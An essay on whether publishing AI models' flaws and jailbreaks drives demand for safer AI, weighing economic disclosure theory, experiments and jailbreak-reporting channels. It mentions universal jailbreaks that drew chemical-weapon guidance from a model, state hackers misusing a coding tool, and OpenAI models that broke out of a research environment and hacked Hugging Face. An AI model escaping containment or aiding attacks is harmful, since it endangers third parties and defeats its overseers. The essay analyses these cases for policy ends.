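# Whether Disclosing AI Models' Limits and Jailbreaks Creates Demand for Safer AI

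## The argument that candour about flaws sells safer AI

Companies that build large AI models often publish accounts of what the models get wrong and how people have got past their protections. Some in the industry think this helps sales because customers who see the flaws and what the company did about them buy with more confidence, and competitors then have to do the same. Daniela Amodei, president and co-founder of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, made this argument at WIRED magazine's Big Interview event in December 2025. She compared Anthropic's reports on its models' limits and jailbreaks to a carmaker's release of crash-test studies. A film of a dummy going through the windscreen may alarm a buyer, but a buyer who learns that the maker then changed the car may want it more. She said no customer asks for a less safe product. She also argued that because so many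 firms now build their daily work on AI, Anthropic's products become an informal minimum standard, since a firm used to a model that makes things up less often has little reason to switch to one that does so more often.

Anthropic had been making this argument for some time. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*, a 2024 profile, quoted another co-founder, Jack Clark, as saying the company would show "that a safer technology makes more money". Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother and Anthropic's chief executive, was still making the argument in November 2026, when he told investors that the company had chosen to sell mainly to businesses because this was "synergistic" with its focus on safety, according to Gomez's *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture*. Days later Anthropic's shares began trading at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according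 to The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker*.

Success on that scale is consistent with the bet but doesn't confirm it. The headline of Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, published when the company was worth $183 billion, credited safety with helping to win over big business. But Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, attributed the later growth partly to demand for Anthropic's coding tools, and a firm can buy a good coding tool without reading about its flaws.

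### What developers publish

A model's safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and access rules that keep it from causing harm. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model to do what its safeguards are meant to block, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. Developers look for these weaknesses by red-teaming, which means attacking their own system or inviting others to attack it.

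Much of what they find goes into the system card, a report the developer publishes with a model, covering its abilities, tests, failures and safeguards. System cards cover much more than weapons and hacking. When critics called Claude politically biased, Dario Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, cited the system cards of two recent models as evidence of progress towards neutrality. Jailbreak reports are narrower, covering how far an attacker got and what the developer changed afterwards.

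Incident reports cover what happens outside testing. Anthropic disclosed that in September 2025 it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool to try to break into roughly 30 targets. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* noted that the company cited the case again in its filing for its stock-market listing. OpenAI also published details of a two-week pause in parts of its training and of the new controls it was adding after its models broke out of a controlled research environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Kahn reported.

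The law requires some of this disclosure. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, requires the largest developers to make their safety protocols public. Securities law requires a company that sells shares to list its risks, and nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page filing does so, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, so a customer learns little about Anthropic's character from the length of its list. The crash-test argument is about what a company discloses voluntarily.

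### Five premises

For candour to make AI safer by way of the market, five things have to hold.

1. Information: what a developer discloses tells buyers something true and useful about how safe its product is.
2. Demand: buyers prefer safer products enough to switch supplier or pay for them.
3. Trust: buyers take an admitted flaw as a sign of care.
4. Coverage: the safety that buyers reward covers the harms that matter.
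5. Rivalry: competitors respond by becoming safer themselves.

Disclosure may not give buyers the information the argument assumes, though this looks like the easiest of its assumptions to grant. A developer that reports twenty jailbreaks may have weaker safeguards than one that reports two, or it may have searched ten times as hard. Buyers can't tell which from the count alone. They can compare cars because the best-known crash ratings come from governments and insurers, who run the same test on every car. Amodei's comparison was with a carmaker's own studies, but to know whether a rival would score lower, a buyer needs results from the same test on both products.

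No customer asks for a less safe product, but the argument requires a stronger claim about demand. Nearly everyone prefers more safety if they give up nothing to get it. But a safer product may be more expensive, slower or less capable, or its safeguards may refuse harmless requests (over-blocking). The buyer's willingness to pay, the most it would give up for the safer product, has to exceed what it would lose in these ways.

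Daniela Amodei came close to describing such a case in a talk at Stanford's business school, which McDowell (2026) published as a transcript. She said that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which are averse to risk and don't want a model that invents facts or produces harmful output, so safety and revenue were entirely aligned "until pretty recently". Then Anthropic built Mythos, a class of model so capable at hacking that the company held back its general release. She said that customers all wanted it and that refusing them was uncomfortable. The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026) also reported her saying that a new tension had emerged over the pace of deployment. These customers wanted a product sooner than its developer thought safe, which from the developer's side is much the same as asking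 for a less safe product. The Straits Times reported that Dario Amodei later said the delay had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

The crash-test comparison depends mostly on the premise about trust. In Amodei's example, the repair wins over the buyer, and the film of the crash matters because it makes the repair believable. The comparison gives much less support to the argument when a developer admits a flaw that it can't yet fix. Airlines drew the opposite lesson about admitting danger. According to Fortune (2026), they found that voicing a fear about themselves was worse than silence, and they kept even mountains, night flying and maintenance work out of their advertisements in case these made people think of a crash. An admission may look like honesty to a buyer who assumes that rivals have undisclosed flaws, but it just looks like a flaw to a buyer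 who takes rivals' silence at face value.

The argument seems weakest on harm to third parties, which economists call an externality. The examples Amodei gave at Stanford of what businesses don't want, invented facts and harmful answers, mostly hurt the person or firm that buys or uses the product. Her definition of safety in the same talk was far wider and included chemical and biological weapons, cyber warfare and the integrity of elections, where most of the victims would have bought nothing. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of helping somebody do $1 billion of damage to strangers. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but a law firm that uses the model to draft contracts bears almost none of it. Even with excellent information and complete trust in the developer, the firm could have no commercial reason to pay to remove the risk.

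Dario Amodei has in effect conceded this. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board can weigh a public mission against investors' returns. Amodei told Perrigo that this lets the company do the right thing by "people outside the market transaction who didn't consent to that transaction". That protection would come from the company's legal structure and its founders' intentions, not from its customers.

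Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, made a related complaint that Anthropic wrote at length about what could go wrong for shareholders but said little about the risks to everybody else. Anthropic does name catastrophic and existential risks to humanity in the filing, but a securities filing is written for investors, who read about a catastrophe there chiefly for what it would do to their shares. Disclosure written for customers likewise emphasises what matters to customers.

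Anthropic uses the term "race to the top" for the hope that rivalry will lead developers to match or exceed a competitor's safety practices. There is some evidence of this. Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safety measures, and Perrigo noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. Publishing a policy does not in itself make a model safer, though, and Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, warned in the same profile that voluntary processes of this kind "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

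Anthropic's leaders have described rivals in ways that fit badly with a race to the top. In 2024 Dario Amodei compared the industry to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both end up worse off, because the market was rewarding companies that took risks. He wanted to change that, so the race to the top was then more an aim than a description of the industry. In June 2026 Daniela Amodei defended giving Mythos first to vetted organisations so that defenders had a head start, saying that if Anthropic didn't one day release such a model to the public, "another A.I. company will", according to Observer's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Charts Leaner A.I. Strategy* (2026). The listing documents include a warning that the wider industry may not adopt similar safety measures, but this is weak evidence because such documents list even unlikely risks. Thezvi's reading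 of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* is perhaps more telling. In that reading, Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and won't slow the development of its most advanced models unless the rest of the industry does too.

### Three conclusions of different strength

People who cite the crash-test comparison can be making any of three claims. The weakest is that candour wins customers for the firm that practises it. A stronger claim is that candour makes the whole market safer. The strongest is that it makes the market safe enough for society to manage without AI safety laws.

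| Premise | Candour wins customers for one firm | Candour makes the market safer | It does so well enough without law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Buyers need only believe the disclosures | Needed | Needed, from every major developer |
| Demand | Needed | Needed | Needed, even when safety costs speed or ability |
| Trust | Needed | Needed | Needed, even for flaws with no repair yet |
| Coverage | Not needed | Needed only for third-party harm | Needed in full |
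| Rivalry | Not needed | Needed for more than a small effect | Needed, including from the least careful developer |

The claim about one firm can be true even if the disclosures make nobody safer, because a thick system card can win customers merely by reassuring them. Even large sales by Anthropic therefore can't establish either of the stronger claims. The claim about one firm is also hard to reconcile with the rivalry premise, because once every competitor is equally candid and equally safe, candour no longer gives buyers a reason to choose Anthropic.

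A market can become a little safer when customers switch to a safer product, even if rivals don't respond. But rivals must also improve to produce the effect Amodei described, a minimum level of safety across the whole industry. Even then, the products may be safer only for customers. Competition could reduce invented facts by 90% without changing the risk of a biological attack.

Disclosure would have to achieve the most if it were to replace law. Improving the average developer's conduct wouldn't be enough, because one careless company with a capable model can do damage that the others' care doesn't undo. The response to disclosure would also have to come before the harm.

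Neither Amodei holds this last view. Daniela's talk of informal minimum standards comes closest, but she said at Stanford that sensible regulation will also be needed, with companies seeing how people abuse the technology and regulators providing an enforced framework. Dario Amodei goes further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, arguing that transparency laws were the right step while the risks were still unclear, but that it is now time for binding rules that require third-party testing and let the government block a model's release. He models these rules on the regulation of cars, aircraft and drugs, and so treats the car industry as a case where buyers were not enough, while Daniela uses it to show what buyers can achieve.

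### The charge of fear-mongering

Anthropic's support for such laws has led some critics to argue that its candour is self-interested. In October 2025 Clark published an essay that, according to the technology news site 404 Media, urged AI companies to be transparent about what they are building and to listen to people's concerns. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture here means that a company frightens legislators into passing rules that it can afford to obey and smaller competitors can't.

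Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Dario Amodei published his statement on American AI leadership. He didn't name Sacks, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) linked the statement to him. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's principle includes honesty about risks as well as benefits. SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, an exemption that Anthropic had backed and proposed in an early form. Anthropic works with tens of thousands of startups, so harming them would make no sense for the company.

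The exemption is a decent answer to the complaint about startups. It doesn't fully answer the capture charge, since rules that bind only the largest developers could still favour those that already have the staff and procedures to comply. But Sacks's charge fits some kinds of candour better than others. A company that wants to frighten legislators has reason to describe AI in general as dangerous, but much less reason to publish how often its own safeguards fail, which embarrasses it in front of customers. Admitting dangers in its own models can still benefit the company, because announcing that a model is too good at hacking to release also advertises the model. A true report can be useful even if the motive for publishing it is bad, just as a crash-test film informs the buyer whatever the carmaker hoped to gain from it. Sacks's charge does weaken the trust premise, because a customer who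 accepts it will take an admitted danger as lobbying and not as a sign of care.

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after he had left his White House post, and added that an AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", like the state offices that license American drivers, with long queues of models waiting for approval. In the same dispute, the investor Gavin Baker blamed Dario Amodei for turning the public against the technology. Kahn reported Amodei's reply that warnings from AI leaders were not the main cause of the public's hostility, which he called "a crisis of trust". Amodei didn't think a glitzy marketing campaign could end it. He said companies would have to deliver the benefits they had promised, such as cures for cancer, and that Anthropic had not yet done so. He was talking about the general public, not firms choosing a supplier, but his view of what candour can do is more modest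 than the one in his sister's crash-test comparison.

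## Why a seller might reveal its own product's flaws

In one economic theory, a purely selfish seller can gain by revealing its product's faults, even if nobody trusts it, because buyers would assume something worse if it kept quiet. This is the best theoretical support for the idea that markets lead sellers to disclose flaws without a law requiring it. The theory grew out of a more pessimistic account of what happens when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones.

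### When buyers can't tell good from bad

Akerlof (1970) gave that account in *The Market for "Lemons"*, with the example of used cars. Someone who has driven a car for a year knows whether it is a lemon, the American term for a bad car. A buyer can't tell, so good cars and lemons have to sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owner of a good car, who keeps it. The cars still on sale are then worse on average, and buyers offer less for them.

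Autor's (2004) MIT economics lecture notes, *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, give a numerical example of this. Suppose buyers would pay $2,000 for a good car and $1,000 for a lemon if they could tell them apart, while owners would accept $1,600 and $800. If half the cars are lemons, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $1,500. Owners of good cars want $1,600, so they withdraw, and once buyers realise that only lemons are left, they won't pay more than $1,000. Buyers and sellers lose the combined gain of $400 that each sale of a good car would have produced. If only 40% of the cars were lemons, the average would be $1,600 and the good cars would stay on the market. The damage therefore depends on the share of bad products as well as on how little buyers know.

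With many grades of quality, the market can disappear. In Akerlof's example, quality is spread evenly from very bad to very good, and buyers value every car at one and a half times what its owner does. If the price is $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell, so the average car on offer is worth about $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer. Buyers won't pay $1,000 for that. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the better cars then withdraw them and the average value falls in proportion. No cars sell at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

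Akerlof also pointed out that this weakens the incentive to make good products. When buyers judge a product by the average quality on the market, a seller who improves its own product raises that average slightly. The seller bears the whole cost of the improvement but shares the reward with all its competitors.

He listed some institutions that deal with the problem. Guarantees move the risk of a bad product from the buyer to the seller. Brand names let a disappointed customer retaliate by not buying from the brand again. Licences show that doctors or barbers have reached some minimum standard. The list doesn't include a seller's own claim that its product is good. The owners of a good car and a lemon can both say that their car runs well, so buyers have no reason to believe either.

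### Why staying silent can cost more than admitting a flaw

The outcome is very different if buyers can check what the seller tells them. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains this with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The buyer can't see inside. The seller knows how many apples there are and can't lie about the number, because the buyer will count them later, but he can be vague or leave the box unlabelled.

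Suppose a seller leaves a box of apples unlabelled. A rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. If the seller writes "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Buyers always assume the lowest number the label allows, so the seller earns the most by stating the exact number.

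Economists call this unraveling, because sellers reveal their quality one after another until almost none stay silent. In a 1979 working paper, later published as *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom similarly concluded that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product.

Grossman noted that the result is fairly obvious where sellers compete, because a good seller will want to distinguish itself from bad ones. He was more interested in a monopolist selling a new product to customers who know little about it and will never buy again. Such a seller has the strongest temptation to mislead, yet in his model it still reveals everything. A law requiring disclosure would then add nothing to a law against lying. This is close to the strongest claim anyone makes for candour in AI, that the market can do without safety laws, although someone must still punish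 false statements.

Autor describes the lemons result and the unraveling result as roughly inverses of each other. In the lemons result, bad products lower the price of good ones. In the unraveling result, each good seller that proves its quality leaves a worse group behind, which lowers the price of the bad products. Which result occurs depends on whether sellers have a believable way to prove their quality and how much it costs them.

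### Five developers

Suppose that five AI developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and that buyers pay whatever score they expect. A buyer who expects a 50 pays 50. (This takes the demand premise for granted.)

If no developer can prove its score, buyers pay the average, 50, for every model. Suppose safer models cost more to make, so that each developer needs a price of at least four-fifths of its score to stay in business. The top two need 72 and 56, so they leave. The remaining three scores average 30, so the price falls to 30, and the developer with a score of 50 leaves because it needs 40. The last two average 20, and the developer with a score of 30 leaves because it needs 24. Only the least safe developer remains, as in Akerlof's market.

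If we ignore production costs and every developer can prove its score for free, the developer at 90 reveals its score, because buyers then pay it 90 instead of 50. The other four average 40, so the developer at 70 reveals its score too. The remaining three average 30, so the developer at 50 does the same. The last two average 20, so the developer at 30 also reveals its score. The developer at 10 gains nothing by revealing its score, but buyers can now work it out and pay 10.

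The developer whose model scores 30 would have preferred a market in which nobody published, since its model sold for 50 there. It publishes its poor score only because the model would now sell for 20 if it stayed silent. This is quite different from Daniela Amodei's crash-test story. Here a model that scores 30 still sells for 30, and buyers learn nothing about the developer's character from its candour. Nearly every developer is candid, so if one AI company stands out for its candour, either unraveling has not gone very far in that market or the company is publishing for some other reason.

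Disclosure usually costs something. If it costs 15, the developers at 90 and 70 still reveal and keep 75 and 55, more than the 50 each would get if everyone stayed silent. The other three average 30, so the developer at 50 also reveals, because it keeps 35. The last two average 20. The developer at 30 would keep only 15 by revealing, so it and the developer at 10 stay silent.

A cost of 15 allows another stable result. If buyers assume that any silent developer has a score of 10, the developer at 30 prefers to reveal and keep 15. Then only the developer at 10 stays silent, so the buyers' assumption is correct. The same scores and cost can therefore lead either three or four developers to reveal, depending on how suspicious buyers were at the start.

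Finally, suppose disclosure costs 15 and buyers wrongly assume that a silent developer's product is of average quality, worth 50. The developers whose products are worth 90 and 70 still reveal their quality, but the developer at 50 and the two below it do better by staying silent. Buyers then pay 50 each for three products that are worth 30 on average.

| Safety score | Free disclosure, sceptical buyers | Disclosure costs 15, sceptical buyers | Disclosure costs 15, buyers read silence as 50 |
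|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Reveals, keeps 90 | Reveals, keeps 75 | Reveals, keeps 75 |
| 70 | Reveals, keeps 70 | Reveals, keeps 55 | Reveals, keeps 55 |
| 50 | Reveals, keeps 50 | Reveals, keeps 35 | Silent, gets 50 |
| 30 | Reveals, keeps 30 | Silent, gets 20 | Silent, gets 50 |
| 10 | Silent, gets 10 | Silent, gets 20 | Silent, gets 50 |

(The middle column shows the case in which three developers reveal.)

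Making disclosure free would hardly help in the last case. The developer at 50 would gain nothing by revealing its result, and the two below it would lose. Gullible buyers are therefore a harder problem than expensive tests, and one that a subsidy for testing wouldn't solve. A rule requiring every seller to publish its result would avoid the problem. Some cities have such a rule for restaurants' hygiene grades.

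So far the scores have been fixed, so disclosure has only shown buyers which products are safe. To make the market safer, it has to give developers a reason to improve. Suppose the developer with a score of 30 could raise it to 50. If no developer can prove its score, the market average rises from 50 to 54, so the developer and each of its rivals gain 4. If disclosure is free and buyers are sceptical, the developer gains 20 and its rivals gain nothing. But if buyers assume a silent developer scores 50 and disclosure costs 15, the developer gets 50 with or without the improvement. It would have to score above 65 for publishing to be worth the cost. So when buyers are too trusting, the developers with the most room to improve have the least reason to do so.

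### What has to be true for this to work

Grossman distinguished claims that can be verified from those that can't. Anyone with a scale can check a diamond's weight, but a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is too vague for anyone to prove false. AI developers make both kinds of claims. "Our safest model yet" is like the doctor's claim, while a statement that a named outside team spent a set number of hours attacking the model and found no universal jailbreak is closer to the diamond's weight. The next section examines how much of what developers publish can actually be verified.

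If quality is too hard to describe or check, a seller may still be able to offer a warranty. In Grossman's example, a buyer can't judge how well a car is built but can easily tell when it breaks down. A seller who offers less than a full warranty against breakdown makes buyers suspicious, just as a seller who leaves the apples unlabelled does. A warranty could work for some AI failures, such as a model inventing a court case in a legal brief. It is of little use when a stranger uses a jailbreak to get help with a crime, because the developer's customer may never learn that the model failed.

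Besides paying for a test, a seller has to explain the results to buyers. Grossman pointed out that a doctor who wanted to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers might first have to give the patient four years of medical school. Similarly, a long technical report on a model's safeguards is little help if the person choosing the model can't follow it. Testing costs can also keep some sellers out of the market. In another of Autor's examples, buyers value paintings at 50% more than their owners do, and an appraisal costs $5,000. The owner of a painting worth $8,000 to him could sell it for $12,000 with an appraisal, but he would have only $7,000 left after paying for it, so he doesn't get one. He can't sell the painting without an appraisal either, because buyers expect unappraised paintings to be junk. A small AI developer with a decent product and few customers could be shut out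 in the same way if buyers came to expect expensive outside testing.

The seller must also know its own product's quality, and buyers must know that it does. An apple seller can easily meet this condition, but an AI developer knows only about the weaknesses its red-teamers found. Suppose two untested developers join the five, and buyers expect a score of 50 from each. Even if disclosure is free and buyers are perfectly rational, the developer at 30 now does better by staying silent. Buyers would expect an average of 35 from the silent group, which consists of the two untested developers and the developers at 30 and 10.

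Developers with bad results may not be able to hide among the untested ones for long. The untested developers also get 35, and each could do better by testing privately and publishing only a good result. As more of them did this, buyers who knew that testing had become normal would be less likely to believe that a silent developer hadn't tested, though they would still see only the good results.

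### Do people distrust silence?

In Grossman's model, buyers always assume the worst when a seller stays silent. Jin, Luca and Martin tested whether real people do this in a laboratory game (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021). A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then had to act. They also asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and asked receivers what they believed about the information.

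Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unraveling was much less complete than the theory predicts. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, which is the situation in the last column of the table above. The experiment doesn't show how large this mistake would be among firms buying AI.

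Jin and colleagues found that receivers were too trusting "in the absence of repeated feedback". People who repeatedly learn what a silent seller was hiding may well become more suspicious. Buyers of AI get this feedback about only some flaws. A firm whose model invents facts will probably notice within weeks, but a firm whose model is easy to jailbreak may use it for years without finding out, so it has few chances to learn that the developer's silence was a bad sign. Corporate buyers with security staff might be warier than participants in a laboratory experiment, but only if they had already learned to be suspicious of silence.

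### An experimental market for AI systems

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small market in AI systems to see how buyers use the information they get. They recruited 330 people through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. Each person made 30 decisions, ten in each of three tasks: judging whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine or fake. Each time, they could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence, for every correct answer, and found out after each decision whether the answer was right.

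Good systems gave the right answer 90% of the time, and lemons 15% of the time on average. Three of the ten systems were lemons in the low-density market, six in the medium one and nine in the high one. The ten systems changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it, but the proportion of lemons stayed the same.

The experiment also varied what participants could see. With no disclosure, they saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they saw each system's accuracy score from testing. A low score always meant a lemon, but one lemon in three had a high score, like a product that does well on a benchmark and badly in use. With full disclosure, participants also saw a score for the quality of the data behind the system, which showed whether its accuracy would hold up on new cases. The two scores together identified the good systems with certainty. At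 each density, the no-disclosure and partial-disclosure conditions had 50 participants each. Full disclosure was tested only in the high-density market, with 30 participants.

Based on earlier studies of these tasks, the researchers expected participants to be right about 55% of the time on their own. The experiment's settings imply the following chances of a correct answer for someone who hands over the decision and uses the information shown as well as possible.

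| Lemons among the ten systems | No disclosure | Accuracy scores only | Accuracy and data quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | Not tested |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | Not tested |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

A person who expects to be right 55% of the time should therefore always delegate in the low-density market, only with the accuracy scores in the medium-density market, and only with full disclosure in the high-density market.

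Without disclosure, participants delegated less when there were more lemons, but they adjusted much too little. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their estimates didn't improve much over 30 rounds, even though they got immediate feedback on every decision. This casts doubt on the hope that buyers will learn the quality of a market from experience.

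Accuracy scores helped participants choose better systems. They cut the odds of picking a lemon by about 91% in the low-density market, 60% in the medium one and 55% in the high one. They didn't significantly change the share of decisions that participants handed over to AI in any of the markets. In the low-density market, participants with the scores earned 36.4 more coins per task than those without, or about 1.2 more correct answers in ten. In the medium-density market they earned 23.8 more coins, or about 0.8 more correct answers in ten. In the high-density market, which had nine lemons, the gain was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance.

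Erlei and colleagues suggest that the scores helped less in the worse markets partly because ambiguous information takes more mental effort to use. But some of the decline comes from the experiment's design. In the market with nine lemons, three lemons and the only good system have high accuracy scores. Even someone who rules out every low-scoring system and picks at random from the other four will get a lemon three times out of four. A true but incomplete disclosure helps buyers much less when most of the products that look good on it are bad.

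These results are mildly encouraging for a company that hopes candour will sell its product. Buyers used the information and moved towards the better systems, even though the information was incomplete. But the market as a whole didn't grow, so a good developer would gain customers from worse developers rather than from people who had been avoiding AI.

With full disclosure, participants could see exactly which system was right 90% of the time, and they avoided the bad systems almost entirely, but they delegated only about 58% of their decisions. They earned 91.4 more coins per task than people with no information in the same market, roughly three more correct answers in ten, but about a fifth less than they could have earned by delegating everything. The researchers offer several possible explanations, including overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and a distrust of AI that the scores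 didn't remove. The experiment can't distinguish between them. The finding also rests on just 30 people, all in a market where nine of the ten systems were bad, which may have put some of them off the tenth. Still, it suggests that buyers won't necessarily adopt a good product even when they have all the facts about it.

The experiment is also hard to apply directly to companies choosing a model. Its lemons were right only 15% of the time on tasks with two possible answers, where guessing would have been right half the time. Real products are seldom that much worse than guessing, so labels that steer buyers away from bad ones would probably help less. Prices were also fixed, and the participants were members of the public playing for very small sums.

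More importantly for the theory of unraveling, the experiment had no sellers. The researchers decided what to disclose, and participants knew how often a high accuracy score belonged to a lemon. Participants never had to interpret a developer's silence, because in each market either every system had a score or none did. The study therefore tests whether buyers can use honest information, but not whether developers would volunteer it, which is where Jin and colleagues found the theory failing.

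Erlei and colleagues recommend simple disclosures that buyers can act on over complete ones, and would put them where buyers make their decision instead of in separate documents. They would also have regulators enforce a standard format, so that developers can't choose only the flattering numbers. System cards, by contrast, are long and separate from the product, and each developer largely decides what goes into its own.

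The experiment treated quality as accuracy and the data behind it, and did not test resistance to misuse. The researchers acknowledge that safety is harder to measure and explain, so users might underestimate risks even under full disclosure. A participant who picked a lemon got a wrong answer and lost money within seconds, but a model with weak safeguards against misuse can answer all of its buyer's questions correctly, so for that buyer it isn't a lemon.

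## Whether buyers can check and compare what AI developers disclose

Buyers can use developers' accounts of their safeguards to choose between products only if outsiders can check those accounts and rival developers report the same kind of information. Most of what AI developers publish doesn't meet both conditions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that AI companies don't make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety" that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. She was writing about the risk of people losing control of AI, which there is no settled way to measure. Claims about jailbreaks should be easier to check, because a tester can show that a jailbreak works by using it. But outsiders often can't report what they find, or can't discuss it afterwards.

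### Who can report a jailbreak, and who can publish it

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the main developers' reporting channels as they stood in August. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. Both have tried to get developers to act on jailbreaks, so they know the process well and have a stake in changing it.

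| Developer and type of harm | How an outsider can report a jailbreak | Whether the outsider can publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | Bounty programme, by application | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, hacking with its Fable 5 model | Open to anyone, unpaid | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| OpenAI, weapons of mass destruction | Bounty programme, by application | Only with OpenAI's consent |
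| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | No agreed process |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | No agreed process |
| Meta | Security programme excludes jailbreaks | No agreed process |

The two bounty programmes pay people for what they find but require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to reveal jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Researchers who aren't accepted, or who won't sign, have no safe way to tell either company about a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a chemical weapon.

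Anthropic's channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks is much more open. Researchers don't have to sign an NDA, and they can report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic set the channel up after the US government reportedly had Fable 5 suspended, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this outside pressure explains the difference better than the size of the risk does. Anthropic's page on Fable 5 confirms that the channel exists, on the bug-reporting site HackerOne. It covers only cyber jailbreaks that researchers find in that one model, and Anthropic reviews the submissions.

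Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found a thumbs-down button that gave no acknowledgement and a legal form with no commitment to act. Neither had space to describe how a jailbreak worked. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, as it was then called, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. The company may have read the email and fixed the problem, but neither he nor its customers could tell. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits.

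The developers that do accept reports also grade them, usually against criteria they don't publish. In Gleave's experience, companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't promise to act. Developers like to advertise that a model withstood outside red-teaming, and they can keep doing so if they decide a submission doesn't qualify as a universal jailbreak. The person who submitted it can't object publicly without breaking the NDA.

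Testing programmes that require an NDA can still make a model safer, since the developer learns about flaws and can fix them, but they do little for the buyer. A system card might mention that outside experts attacked the model, but the NDA stops those experts from adding to the account or correcting it. The requirement may also deter some good testers. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA for the privilege of telling an organisation what is wrong with it. One user of the technology forum Hacker News, whose interests matched a recent OpenAI bounty, wrote that signing an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask".

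### Why a count of jailbreaks doesn't measure safety

Even if these restrictions disappeared and every developer published every jailbreak it knew about, buyers couldn't rank the products by counting jailbreaks, because the counts depend on how much each developer tested. For example, if developer A pays for 10,000 hours of red-teaming and reports five jailbreaks, while developer B pays for 100 hours and reports one, A's testers found one jailbreak per 2,000 hours and B's found one per 100. A's rate is a twentieth of B's, but a buyer who sees only the counts will choose B, so A loses a customer because it tested more.

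Jailbreaks per hour is a better measure, but it can also be misleading. With so few jailbreaks, luck can affect the comparison. If both models were equally hard to break and the six jailbreaks turned up at random over the 10,100 hours, the chance that at least one fell within B's 100 hours would be about 6%. Testers also tend to find the easy jailbreaks first, so the rate usually falls the longer they search. If A's testers found two of their five in the first 100 hours, A did worse than B for the same effort, even though its overall rate is far lower.

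Two honest developers could also report very different totals for the same weakness, depending on what they count as one jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that found "tens to hundreds" of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple techniques that were already public. Such a model may have hundreds of jailbreaks if every combination counts separately, but only a few if combinations that exploit the same weakness count as one.

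A fair comparison would need the same testers, or equally skilled and equally paid ones, to spend the same number of hours on each model with the same level of access. They would have to try to get help with the same categories of harm, count separate jailbreaks by the same rule and grade the results on the same severity scale. The results would apply only to the versions tested, because developers change their safeguards after release.

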